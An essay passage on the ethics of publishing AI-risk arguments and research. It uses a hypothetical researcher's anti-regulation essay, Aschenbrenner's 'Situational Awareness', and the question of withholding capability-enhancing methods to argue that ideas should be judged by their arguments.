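Suppose Ines's essay persuades legislators to drop a bill, and powerful AI arrives a year sooner. A housemate who puts p(doom) at 40% may say the essay did more harm than any job could have. But the essay worked only by convincing people, and if its argument is sound, they were right to be convinced. To condemn Ines for the essay's effects, the housemate has to assume the argument is wrong. If the housemate can show that, she should publish her reasons.

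The housemate might answer that people believe false things all the time, and that good manners aren't worth risking extinction. The objection is serious, but it also applies to people on her own side, whose ideas helped inspire the leading laboratories. Warnings about superhuman AI have probably sped up its development more than any sceptic's essay has, yet few people in the community shun those who wrote them.

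*Situational Awareness* is a real example. In that 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on an OpenAI safety team, argued that AI could match human researchers by about 2027 and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Such an essay may well encourage a race. He also founded an investment firm focused on AI, which could profit if his forecast came true. Under the test, critics should answer his forecast and his case for racing with arguments. They can fairly ask whether he disclosed the firm, and judge its investments as they would anyone else's.

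Some publications speed up AI whether or not they convince anyone. If Ines's evidence that AI systems rarely deceive includes a cheaper way to train them, a company can use the method and ignore her conclusion. Publishing the method is then more like taking an action than stating a view, and her colleagues can fairly ask her to leave it out, as Anthropic once generally withheld research that would make AI more capable. Leaving it out makes her claim harder to check, so she would need to show the full work to a few reviewers, including at least one who doubts her. If the evidence makes no sense without the method, she has to either withhold a reassuring result or publish a method that speeds up AI, and people who disagree about how dangerous that is will disagree about which she should do.
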